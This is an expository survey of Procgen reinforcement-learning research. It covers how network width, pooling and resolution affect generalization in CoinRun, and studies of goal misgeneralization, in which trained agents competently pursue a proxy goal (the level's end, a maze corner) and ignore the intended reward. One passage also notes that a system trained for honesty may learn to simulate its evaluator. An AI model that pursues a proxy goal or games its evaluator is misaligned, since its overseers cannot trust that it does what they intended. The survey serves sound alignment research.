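Across games, pooling helped most where the character moves around a fixed picture. In CoinRun and Ninja the view follows the character, so an obstacle at a given position on the screen always has the same position relative to the player, and the flattened network's separate weights for each position make more sense. On the easy setting, the flattened network did better in these two games, especially early in training, although its CoinRun curve showed signs of overfitting. On the hard setting, the pooled network finished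 ahead in both. The best design for CoinRun therefore depends on the difficulty and the length of training.

The learning rate again varied with width, but in the opposite direction. Trumpp and colleagues searched for the best rate at width 2 and then raised it in proportion to the width. This gives 0.0007 at width 4, nearly three times the Procgen paper's rate at that width. They also used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999. The two papers' results therefore can't be plotted as a single curve of score against width.

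Pooling has not become universal in Procgen research. The baseline in Keshari's 2026 study still flattens the last grid.

### Sharper pictures and the size of the linear layer

The choice between flattening and pooling matters more when the pictures are larger. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) modified Procgen to draw the same view at 48 to 112 pixels a side, and trained both designs at widths 2, 3 and 4. Doubling the picture's side length quadruples the number of grid positions, and so the size of the flattened network's linear layer. At width 3 and 96 pixels, this layer holds 3.5 million of the agent's 4.4 million parameters. The pooled agent has about 900,000 parameters at every resolution.

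On unseen easy levels, the best flattened network reached a normalized score of 0.527 at 80 pixels. The best pooled network reached 0.674 at 112 pixels, which is 28% higher. Both networks had width 4, so the difference reflects the combined effect of pooling and higher resolution.

A different comparison from the same study is more informative about width. The best pooled score was about 18% above that of a pooled network with width 2 and the standard 64 pixels, so the smaller network must have scored about 0.57. It still beat every flattened network, including the one with width 4 and 80 pixels, which has almost twelve times as many parameters. On easy levels, changing one layer from flattening to pooling therefore improved the score more than doubling the width and raising the resolution did.

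Trumpp and colleagues attribute the flattened network's best result mostly to its greater width. On hard levels, both designs gained from sharper images, and gained more at width 3 than at width 2. Extra capacity has more room to help when agents are still far from mastering a game.

The study also tried other changes to the flattened network at width 3:

- Cutting the linear layer's outputs from 256 to 50 removes about four fifths of its parameters. Scores on training levels fell, and scores on unseen levels rose, at both 64 and 96 pixels.
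- A fourth residual block makes the network deeper and halves the side of the final grid. This helped more than any other change to the flattened network. Trumpp and colleagues suspect that the smaller linear layer is at least part of the reason.
- Larger filters, 5 × 5 instead of 3 × 3, add parameters and let each grid position see more of the picture. They hurt at 64 pixels and brought no benefit at 96.

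Besides having doubled channels, IMPALA-Large gained depth and lost most of its linear layer. The fourth-block result makes it less likely that the doubled channels alone explain its success.

Resolution mattered most in games with small or distant objects, such as StarPilot and Dodgeball. On hard StarPilot levels, the pooled agent kept improving up to 224 pixels. Higher resolution helped little in CoinRun, since its obstacles are already clear at 64 pixels. Going from 64 to 112 pixels made training take about 2.7 times as long.

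### When a larger network plays worse

Enlarging a network can lower its score. Sokar and Castro (2025), in *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mainly on Atari games with Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates the value of each possible action and learns from stored past play. An IMPALA network with every layer made four times as wide played worse than the original.

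They then enlarged only the fully connected layer after the convolutional layers, until the network had as many parameters as the one widened throughout. Performance fell by nearly as much. In the network widened throughout, this layer also had the largest share of dormant units, whose output is close to zero, while the convolutional layers had few. With average pooling before the enlarged layer, performance rose with network size instead of falling.

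Adding residual blocks before the enlarged layer improved performance dramatically, even though the layer was as large as before. The layer's size is therefore not harmful in every network. Sokar and Castro conclude that the layer has trouble learning useful combinations of the features it receives, and that it does better with fewer features or more abstract ones.

Atari agents train and play on the same game, so these losses are failures of learning rather than of generalization. The Atari experiments also quadrupled both the channels and the units in the next layer, which multiplied the connections between them by 16. In the Impoola experiments, the linear layer keeps its 256 outputs, so its connections only quadruple. This difference, along with the change of algorithm, may explain why widening the IMPALA network lowered scores on Atari and raised them in Procgen. Sokar and Castro also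 tested Rainbow on Procgen, where pooling again improved the enlarged networks.

### Faster learning, better optimization or a different bias

A wider network could score higher on unseen levels for several reasons. It may learn the same things in fewer steps. Its training may also succeed where a narrow network's gets stuck, no matter how long it runs. Or both networks may play the training levels equally well, but the wide one may have learned a solution that works better on new levels. Machine-learning researchers call a tendency to learn some solutions rather than others a bias.

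Faster learning in wider networks is well documented. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained families of networks of different sizes on a range of environments. They converted each game score into the least computation any network in the family needed to reach it, because scores don't rise smoothly with size. Measured this way, performance follows a power law in network size and the number of steps played.

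Comparisons between wide and narrow networks depend on whether they get equal training steps or equal computation. In the Procgen paper, every network trained for 200 million steps, which favors networks that learn more per step. But a network of width 4 needs roughly 16 times as much computation per step as one of width 1, so with equal computation the narrow network could train for many more steps. Hilton and colleagues find that the best network size grows as a power law of the computing budget, so a narrower network is better when the budget is small.

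On unlimited levels, faster learning is enough to explain a wider network's higher score, because every level is new and the training score is in effect a test score. With a fixed set of levels, the training score helps show whether the wider network generalizes better or has learned more. If it also does better on the training levels, it may only have learned more. Similarly, the Nature-CNN fails on Procgen because it hardly learns and so has little to generalize.

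When both networks have nearly mastered the training levels, better learning of those levels explains less of the gap on unseen ones. After training on 500 CoinRun levels, the Nature-CNN and the IMPALA network differ by about 1 percentage point on those levels and by 10 on unseen ones. But the two networks differ in design and are nearly equal in size, so this result is evidence of a bias that comes from design rather than width.

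The 2026 resolution study provides the closest evidence that width itself improves generalization. On the easy setting, most of its networks scored about 0.9 on their training levels, whatever their width, yet the widest flattened network had the best test score among the flattened ones. This suggests that width does more than help a network fit its training levels. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the learning rate rose with width. A network that learns faster also does more of its training on levels it has already mastered, which can help or harm its play on new ones. A cleaner test would stop each network at the same training score and then compare scores on unseen levels.

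### Why extra parameters might favor general solutions

Song and colleagues studied how a network can generalize better despite having more capacity to memorize. They used artificial levels that share the same underlying task and differ only in what the agent sees. One part of the observation shows the task's state in the same way on every level, and a much larger part shows the state scrambled differently on each level.

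In their simplest case, the policy is a matrix that turns the observation into an action. Let s be the state and Ps the best action. The agent sees Cs, where the matrix C is the same on all levels, and Ls, where L differs from level to level. C and L lose no information, so multiplying by the transposed matrix recovers the state: CᵀCs = s and LᵀLs = s. On a single training level, the policy

action = αPCᵀ(Cs) + (1 − α)PLᵀ(Ls)

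is perfect for every value of α, because both terms contain Ps and their weights add up to 1. Only α = 1 works on other levels, where L is different. The training reward can't distinguish these policies, so the result depends on which of them training happens to reach.

Song and colleagues then replaced the policy matrix with a product of several matrices. This adds parameters but no expressive power, since a product of matrices is just another matrix. The generalization gap nevertheless shrank, both when they added matrices and when they widened the middle of a two-matrix product. The final policy also had smaller weights. The extra parameters must therefore have narrowed the gap by changing the path that training took. The extra parameters did not eliminate overfitting, however, and Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of the task, training always leaves the policy partly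 reliant on the level's own scrambling.

The effect was less regular with ordinary neural networks. Wider networks often generalized better on simulated control tasks with ten training levels, but the benefit depended on the task and on the function that each unit applied to its input. For example, extra width helped a simulated swimmer when the units used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

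Another experiment measured how readily networks memorize. The agent saw only the scrambled part of the observation, so it had no general rule to find and had to learn each level separately. The Nature-CNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50, the IMPALA network could memorize 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large couldn't memorize even 2. This is the reverse of their ranking on unseen CoinRun levels. Song and colleagues attribute this to the residual blocks, so the result is evidence about design and depth more than about width.

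They also tested fully connected networks, without convolutional layers, on CoinRun with the picture reduced to 32 × 32 pixels. Adding parameters improved the scores, but these agents trained on unlimited levels, so the improvement could have come from faster learning.

Greater size did not reliably improve generalization when Song and colleagues trained large image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Nearly all of these networks earned the full 10 points on the training levels. On unseen levels, with scores rounded to the nearest half point, residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5, so tripling the depth made almost no difference. Changing the design made a larger difference. VGG-16, a large network without residual connections, scored 3.0, and Inception-ResNet-v2 had the best score, 6.5.

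A network with a better design can still use misleading cues. In the *Sonic the Hedgehog* benchmark, Song and colleagues found that agents relied on the scoreboard and timer, which change as the character advances. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the target score on the training levels. Covering the scoreboard during training raised the test score of the Nature-CNN from 1,052 to 1,141 and that of the IMPALA network from 1,130 to 1,250. The IMPALA network scored higher in both conditions, but covering the scoreboard helped it at least as much.

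## Why scores on unseen levels cannot by themselves reveal the goal

The *Sonic* scoreboard was a misleading cue that lowered agents' scores on new levels, so test scores could reveal the problem. In CoinRun, the right-hand end is a cue that never fails on new levels, so we can't tell from scores there whether an agent is heading for the end or the coin.

### Equal reward on every level

Collecting the coin is the intended objective, because that is what the reward pays for. Reaching the right-hand end is a proxy goal, meaning another aim that earns the same or nearly the same reward in training. Let D be the level distribution, R the intended reward and R′ a reward for the proxy goal. Let π be a policy that pursues R, and π′ an equally skilful policy that pursues R′. Write R(π, ℓ) for the average reward that π earns under R on level ℓ, and suppose that

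R(π′, ℓ) = R(π, ℓ) for every level ℓ that D can produce.

The two policies then also have the same expected score on any set of these levels, whether 100 training levels, 100,000 training levels or unseen levels, so they have the same generalization gap. An agent with either aim could therefore have achieved the IMPALA network's near-perfect test scores in CoinRun. Testing on more levels from D would only measure the shared expected score more precisely.

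*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) relates this to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program infers a reward function from observed behavior. Some ambiguities are harmless. For example, giving 20 points for the coin instead of 10 doesn't change the best way to play any possible level. But a reward for the coin and a reward for the right-hand end have the same best way to play only when the coin is at the end. An observer who sees only ordinary levels can't tell which of the two rewards explains the agent's behavior.

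Equal scores can also hide other differences. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes an experiment in which a simple oscillator that doesn't use sensor input was competitive with trained neural networks at moving simulated robots. With noise in the sensors, the networks got much worse, while the oscillator kept working. The usual benchmark had no such noise, so its scores didn't show this difference.

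### The share of distinguishing levels

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument precise by classifying levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. It is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal under R′ falls short of the best possible reward under R by more than a chosen amount C. In a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, one right-running policy may bump into the coin and another may jump over it. Both are optimal for reaching the end, but the level is distinguishing because the second policy misses the coin.

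Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution, not the mixing weight from Song and colleagues' example. When α is 0, as in ordinary CoinRun, every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal also earns the highest possible reward. PPO therefore cannot raise the average reward by replacing a perfect right-runner with a perfect coin-seeker, or the reverse.

This holds for optimal policies. An agent that is still learning may find one aim easier to pursue than the other, and the rewards it collects can affect which it learns first.

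A small positive share α of distinguishing levels in training may not be enough to correct the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale rewards so that each level is worth between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. Real training stops short of the best possible score, say within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training can stop at the proxy policy. If a share β of the levels is distinguishing after training, the same policy can fall short of the best possible score on those levels by more than βC on average across all levels.

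Such a policy would be hard to detect in a test on the training distribution. With α at 0.1%, a CoinRun test of 10,000 episodes includes about ten distinguishing levels. Missing the coin on all ten lowers the completion rate by 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone typically shifts a rate near 98% by about 0.14 points in a test of that size.

The theorem proves only that training can end with the proxy policy, not how likely that is. In one of the mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, agents kept heading for a corner unless the cheese was elsewhere on about 10% of training levels. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly on 2% of levels made a large difference.

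The argument also applies outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers systems that people train to be honest by evaluating their answers. Even if a fallible evaluator happens to be right throughout training, the system may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest.

### Two meanings of diversity

"More diverse training" can mean more levels from the same distribution, or a distribution in which something new varies. If α is the share of distinguishing levels in the distribution, the probability that n training levels include none of them is (1 − α)ⁿ. When α is 0.1%, this probability is 61% for 500 levels and less than 0.01% for 10,000. Drawing more levels therefore makes the agent more likely to meet a few distinguishing ones, but they still make up only about 0.1% of its training. When α is 0, the agent never meets one, however many levels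 it trains on.

Koch and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, far more than CoinRun agents need to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The agents still mostly ignored the coin when it was moved. This kind of failure requires many training levels, because an agent that has only memorized routes will get stuck or die when the level changes, so it can't competently pursue any goal there, intended or not.

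*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a new kind of variation helps. In its grid world, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses a point when a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but each one destroys a monster on contact. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense then. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step tests after most of the monsters were gone, so they picked up fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes. The longer episodes included stretches without monsters, which are rare in 25-step episodes however many an agent plays.

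A designer has to think of such variation before adding it. Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity, because any training environment has many features that never change.

### What the reward leaves open

If two policies earn the same reward, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Shah and colleagues point to the biases of the network and the training algorithm, along with random effects such as the network's initial weights.

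An agent's choice between objects can be predictable even when the training reward never favored one over the other. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Each training maze contained only one object, so the agents were never rewarded for choosing one object over another. Brown and Young then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object each agent reached first. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score. The scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape tended to matter more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training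 persisted after the second.

Network width and the number of training levels could affect an agent's goal through such biases. In Song and colleagues' matrix example, adding parameters changed which of several equally rewarded policies training produced. Koch and colleagues suggest that a larger network may be less likely to adopt a proxy goal when the intended reward is hard to predict, because it can model that reward better. A wider CoinRun network might therefore be more likely to pursue the coin.

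In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent that switched from seeking that end to seeking the coin would keep the same score. The agent's goal could therefore change while the usual score curve stayed flat, and a rising curve is no evidence that the goal has improved.

### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

When an agent dies, gets stuck or acts without direction in a new situation, that is a capability failure. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays competent but pursues a proxy goal. To tell the two apart, researchers need a criterion for when behavior counts as pursuing a goal.

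The final version of Koch and colleagues' paper takes its criterion from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. Their test compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what a system observed and did. One treats the system as an agent that has some goal and usually takes a best action towards it. The other treats it as a device that follows a fixed table from inputs to actions. Neither explanation specifies the goal or the table in advance, so each is a mixture, a weighted average over all the candidates:

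Pagt(τ) = sum over goals R of η(R) × P(τ | R)

Pdev(τ) = sum over tables d of η(d) × P(τ | d)

Here η is the weight that a goal or table has before anyone looks at the trajectory. Both explanations allow for mistakes: the system deviates from the best action, or from its table, with probability ε, and the calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

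P(agent | τ) = Pagt(τ) / (Pagt(τ) + Pdev(τ)).

Koch and colleagues define a policy as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and the agent mixture explains its behavior there better than the device mixture does.

The test of the formula used a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of scripted movement. In the table, a lower negative logarithm means a better explanation.

| Scripted movement | −log Pagt | −log Pdev | P(agent) |
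|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless they hit upon a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old location is about 8 million times as probable under the agent mixture as under the device mixture (a difference of 15.9 in natural log probability). The formula classifies this path and the path to the moved goal as equally agent-like, and only the reward distinguishes them. The random walker also earns little reward, but the formula classifies it as a device, so its failure is one of capability.

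The check shows that the formula can work when the possible goals are the squares of a small grid. Koch and colleagues wrote the movements themselves instead of taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that useful weights over goals are hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. In CoinRun, they instead counted how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also fails to specify how low a "low reward" has to be.

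Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without relying on reinforcement learning. They call behavior consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well. A model misgeneralizes its goal if its behavior in a new situation is consistent with another goal but not the intended one, even though it is capable of achieving the latter. They provisionally call a model capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well with little further training compared with learning it from scratch.

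The capability requirement matters if, for example, the coin sits on a ledge that the agent has never learned to reach. An agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level earns no reward but moves with clear direction, so it meets Koch and colleagues' definition. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a capability failure unless brief training would teach the agent to reach the ledge, and observers can't tell whether it would by watching the agent play.

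Under Shah and colleagues' definition, behavior can be consistent with several goals. On ordinary levels, a good CoinRun agent's play is consistent with both collecting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The question of which is its real goal has no answer until someone specifies a situation in which the two goals require different behavior.

### When better play makes a wrong goal worse

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, explain why methods that usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful if an agent's goal is wrong. They consider an agent that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the present state and action, and a reward model predicts how much reward a state will bring. The agent predicts where several courses of action lead and picks the one with the highest predicted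 reward. A better transition model makes the agent less likely to make mistakes in a new situation. But if the reward model is systematically biased towards the wrong states, better predictions help the agent reach those states.

The standard CoinRun agent has no separate transition model, so the argument applies to it only by analogy. CoinRun also can't show the harm, because missing the coin and dying both earn 0.

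Shah and colleagues describe an experiment that shows this. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that visited them in the right order, and it learned to follow. When the experimenters substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it around the obstacles and scored far below a random policy. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A stuck agent incurs few penalties, while one that follows the wrong partner incurs them repeatedly.

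### Whether a small network can have a goal

Koch and colleagues use the word "goal" to describe behavior, so it can apply even to a network with some 600,000 weights and no memory. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which a system has a goal if treating it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. Neither they nor Shah and colleagues assume that the network represents the goal internally, and Shah and colleagues add that it needs no "desire" to pursue the goal.

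On this view, a system's size and memory matter less than how simple the competing descriptions of it are. Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts much of its behavior. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

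The CoinRun agent may be more like the thermostat. The mechanical rule "run right and jump over obstacles" predicts its behavior about as well as the goal "try to reach the right-hand end". The case for a goal is stronger in a maze. An agent that reliably reaches one corner has to take different turns in every maze, some of them away from the corner, and no fixed rule as short as the CoinRun one predicts those turns.

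## Moving the coin: agents that play well and ignore the reward

Testing whether a CoinRun agent is heading for the coin or for the right-hand end of the level requires moving the coin, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues did in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their paper is the final version of one that Koch and colleagues released in 2021, and other groups have since repeated its CoinRun experiment.

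### A coin in an unexpected place

Langosco and colleagues mostly followed the usual training setup for Procgen's hard setting, with PPO, an IMPALA network without memory, and 200 million steps. The main difference was that they used 100,000 training levels instead of the recommended 500. At about 100 steps per episode, each agent played each level only about 20 times, which left little opportunity to memorize it. The coin was in its usual place, next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level.

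For the test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place the character could reach. The agents still crossed the levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. In the conference version of the paper, they report that the behavior was consistent across ten random seeds, so it isn't a quirk of one training run.

Moving the coin left the agents' skills intact. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a capability failure with an agent whose view of the game they corrupted by changing the contrast.

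### Two kinds of failure and an invisible coin

The game's score doesn't distinguish capability failures from goal misgeneralization, because both earn 0. Langosco and colleagues therefore counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin.

The capability failure rate comes from levels like those in training, and the goal misgeneralization rate comes from levels with a randomly placed coin. Because the levels differ, the two rates can't be added to get a total failure rate. The capability failure rate is also only indirect evidence of how well the agent plays once the coin has moved, although the obstacles are the same.

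Even an agent that ignores coins picks up many of them, because the way to the right-hand end often leads straight through the coin. To find out how many, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch a coin that it couldn't see. For example, if an agent would collect 60% of coins whether or not it could see them, seeing them makes no difference to its success. If it would collect 60% of visible coins but only 20% of invisible ones, it must be steering towards the coins it sees.

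Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this baseline predicts. Langosco and colleagues plot the rates but do not state the size of the difference. Taken at face value, the difference means that the coin influenced the agents somewhat, though they still usually ran past it.

### Replications with other algorithms and baselines

Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different algorithm, a different network and far more levels. They trained on the first 99,999,999 levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and tested on later ones. They used V-MPO, which, like PPO, learns from the current policy's own play. The network had three residual sections with 64, 128 and 128 channels, the same channel counts as the IMPALA network at a width factor of 4. An LSTM after these sections gave the agents memory.

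Shah and colleagues chose the coin's horizontal position in steps of 10% of the level's length, then let the coin fall until it landed on something solid. They trained agents with ten random seeds, kept the best-scoring weights from each run, and tested those weights for 1,000 episodes. When the coin was in the middle of the level, the agents typically ignored it and ran to the end.

They then made the coin invisible and tested the agents again. The average reward was nearly identical, which suggests that the agents collected coins only when they happened to run into them. A difference in skill can't distort this comparison because the same agents played in both conditions. The test is much better evidence than the videos of agents running past the coin, which Shah and colleagues describe as cherry-picked.

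The agents earned no more from visible coins than from invisible ones, and a lack of memory does not explain this, because they had an LSTM. An agent without memory cannot tell that it passed a coin once the coin has left the screen, but one with an LSTM could remember the coin and turn back.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) returned to the setup with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. On 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin, their standard agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time, and their baseline 55.50%.

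This baseline uses a script rather than an invisible coin. The script chooses at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It doesn't use the picture, so it cannot detect monsters, chasms or the coin. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score is quite different from the one in Langosco and colleagues' graph. A member of Langosco's group confirmed that the two groups had used different baselines and called the Armstrong group's scoring method reasonable.

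A raw score is misleading here because an agent could collect more than half of the coins on these levels without seeing anything, as the script's success shows.

Armstrong and colleagues also watched their agent play. On one level it reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin visible on the screen behind it. The agent had already got past the obstacles and didn't need memory to find the coin. On another level it stayed on the left and never approached some monsters near the coin. This looks more like a capability failure, so not every missed coin is a sign of a proxy goal.

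### What could explain the small excess

The standard agent beat the script by 3.63 percentage points. With 50,000 levels for each, the random choice of levels would typically produce a difference of only about 0.3 points, so the 3.63-point gap isn't sampling noise. A second training run might still give a somewhat different score.

Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent did better merely because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and not to get stuck. To collect a coin by accident, an agent has to survive as far as the coin and then happen to touch it. For example, if the trained agent gets as far as the coin on 85% of levels and touches it on 70% of those, it collects 59.5% of the coins. If the script gets that far on only 70% of levels but touches the coin on 79% of those, perhaps because it jumps about more, it collects 55.3%. The inputs are made up, but the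 resulting collection rates are close to the measured ones, even though neither player in the example responds to the coin.

The example also shows that the coin's influence could be larger than the excess. If the trained agent's usual route misses more coins than the script's erratic one, some attraction to the coin could be offsetting part of that shortfall. Only a test with the same agent and an invisible coin can separate these effects.

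Deaths may also complicate Langosco and colleagues' comparison. They count goal misgeneralization only in runs where the agent reaches the end, but they don't explain how their baseline treats runs in which the agent dies first. If the baseline counts every uncollected invisible coin as a miss, even an agent that completely ignores the coin would fall below the baseline if it sometimes died.

A third possibility is that the coin has a weak effect on the agent. In training, the coin and the end wall always appear together, so the network may have learned to respond to either one with the moves that finish a level. Seeing a coin elsewhere could then trigger those moves, which would sometimes bring the character to the coin. This would raise the score a little without making the agent turn back for a coin it had passed.

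In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide evidence that an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun does not respond strongly to the coin. They trained a PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and tested it on 1,000 levels with moved coins. At any step, the agent could let an expert, a second agent trained with moved coins, choose the action. In one set of tests, the agent deferred to the expert whenever it was unsure, for example when its most probable action had a low probability.

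The agent asked for help mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. It had never seen a coin in the middle of a level during training, but meeting one evidently didn't make it less sure of what to do. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking when unsure, probably because random requests also came early in the level, while the agent could still reach the coin easily.

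Trinh and colleagues then trained two controllers on moved-coin levels to decide when the expert should take over. The first, which received the game image, called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second, which received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

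Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all, which is a stronger claim than the experiment supports. The second controller may have relied on ledges because they were a good enough guide, and earlier layers of the network may detect coins even if the second-to-last layer doesn't pass the information on. But the controller could easily have learned to use a strong coin signal in that layer, and it evidently didn't.

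Given this and Shah and colleagues' test with an invisible coin, most of the 3.63 points most likely came from better survival. The agents may still respond weakly to the coin, particularly those of Langosco and colleagues. None of the experiments suggests that agents trained only on ordinary levels reliably seek the coin.

### ACE: learning from changed levels without their rewards

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to test a remedy, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). The algorithm is proprietary and they describe it only briefly, but its main steps are clear.

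The agent first trains on ordinary levels, which provides examples of situations that did and didn't earn a reward. Each example is the last two pictures, with a grey bar that encodes the action taken. The agent then explores 50 levels with moved coins, mainly by moving right, and saves the pictures from the first 50 steps without receiving any reward. ACE compares the new pictures with the old examples and produces two hypotheses about what the reward was for. One amounted to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

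A person then looks at two pictures, one scoring highly under each hypothesis, and chooses the right one. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen hypothesis in place of the game's reward. Armstrong and colleagues also tested a "prudent" version that skips the human choice and pursues the average of the two hypotheses.

| Player | Moved coins collected |
|---|---|
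| Script that ignores the picture | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a human choice | 71.70% |

On the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is good evidence that its goal changed, though the agent still missed 28% of the coins.

The standard agent never trained on changed levels, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The extra 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the original training, but they were practice on the kind of level used in the test. A closer control would give another agent the same practice with the right-hand-end hypothesis as its reward. ACE also needed pictures from changed levels to separate the two hypotheses, and a person to choose between them, so its success isn't evidence that an agent could have identified the coin as the goal from ordinary levels alone.

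### Cheese in the corner of a maze

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a second game, Procgen's Maze, where the cheese is normally at a random spot. They kept the cheese in the top-right corner during training, then put it back at random spots for the test. The agents ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

The maze removes some of the ambiguity of CoinRun. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which makes mazes with exactly one route between any two cells. An agent heading for the corner therefore collects the cheese by accident only if the cheese lies on that route. The maze also has no monsters, so deaths don't complicate the count.

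Abdel Sadek and colleagues built their own version of the corner maze. To measure competence directly, they recorded the reward for the cheese and also calculated what each agent would have earned if the goal had been to reach the corner, a score they never used in training. On levels where the cheese lay elsewhere, this second score indicated that agents with low rewards were still capable of pursuing the corner. Langosco and colleagues had measured capability failures only on training-type levels, so this result fills a gap in the evidence, though for a different game.

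*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in a 5 × 5 region at the corner instead of always in the same spot. It reports that this agent sometimes went to the corner and sometimes to the cheese.

### More than enough levels for competent play

The moved-coin experiments used far more levels than agents need to play unfamiliar levels well. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun sweep, going from 16,000 levels to an unlimited supply raised the IMPALA network's test score by only half a point. Procgen's version of CoinRun is harder, but across the whole suite Cobbe and colleagues found that closing the generalization gap took at most about 10,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues used ten times as many, and Shah and colleagues used ten thousand times as many.

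The margin may be smaller for mazes. In RandomMazes, the earlier game in which the agent sees only a small patch of the maze, success on new mazes still rose from 97.7% with 64,000 training levels to 99.1% with 128,000. Procgen's Maze shows the whole maze and doesn't require memory, so it probably needs fewer training levels.

In CoinRun, competence had levelled off, but the agents still pursued the proxy goal. Training on enough ordinary levels to play new ones almost perfectly is not enough to make an agent seek the coin. These results come from large training sets, and none of the studies compared them with small ones, so they don't establish that the number of levels has no effect on the goal. Comparing Langosco and colleagues' agents with Shah and colleagues' doesn't help much, because the agents differ in algorithm, network, memory and coin placement as well as in the number of levels.

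No published study appears to have varied the number of ordinary training levels and measured which goal the agent learned at each size. Abdel Sadek and colleagues come closest, but they varied the share of distinguishing levels. Shah and colleagues list the effect of scale on goal misgeneralization as a question for future work.

A controlled experiment would train otherwise identical agents on, say, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 ordinary levels, then test each agent with the coin in its usual place, with the coin moved but visible, and with the coin moved and invisible. The first test would measure competence, and the difference between the other two would measure the effect of seeing the coin. Results for the smallest training sets would be the hardest to interpret, because those agents would often die before they got near the moved coin.

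Shah and colleagues' network had as many channels as an IMPALA network of width 4, and its agents still ignored the coin. A wide network can therefore learn the proxy goal, but they didn't train a narrow one for comparison, so their results don't show whether width makes a difference.

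## Which kind of variety changes the goal

CoinRun agents still ran past the coin after training on a larger number of ordinary levels, but moving the coin in a small share of the training levels was enough to change that.

### Moving the coin in 2% of levels

After finding that agents ignored coins that had been moved, Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin at a random spot on some levels and at the right-hand end on the rest. Placing the coin randomly on just 2% of levels made agents much less likely to run to the end without collecting it, and higher percentages reduced the failure further. The standard training set in these experiments has 100,000 levels, so the improvement came from varying the coin's position rather than from the number of levels.

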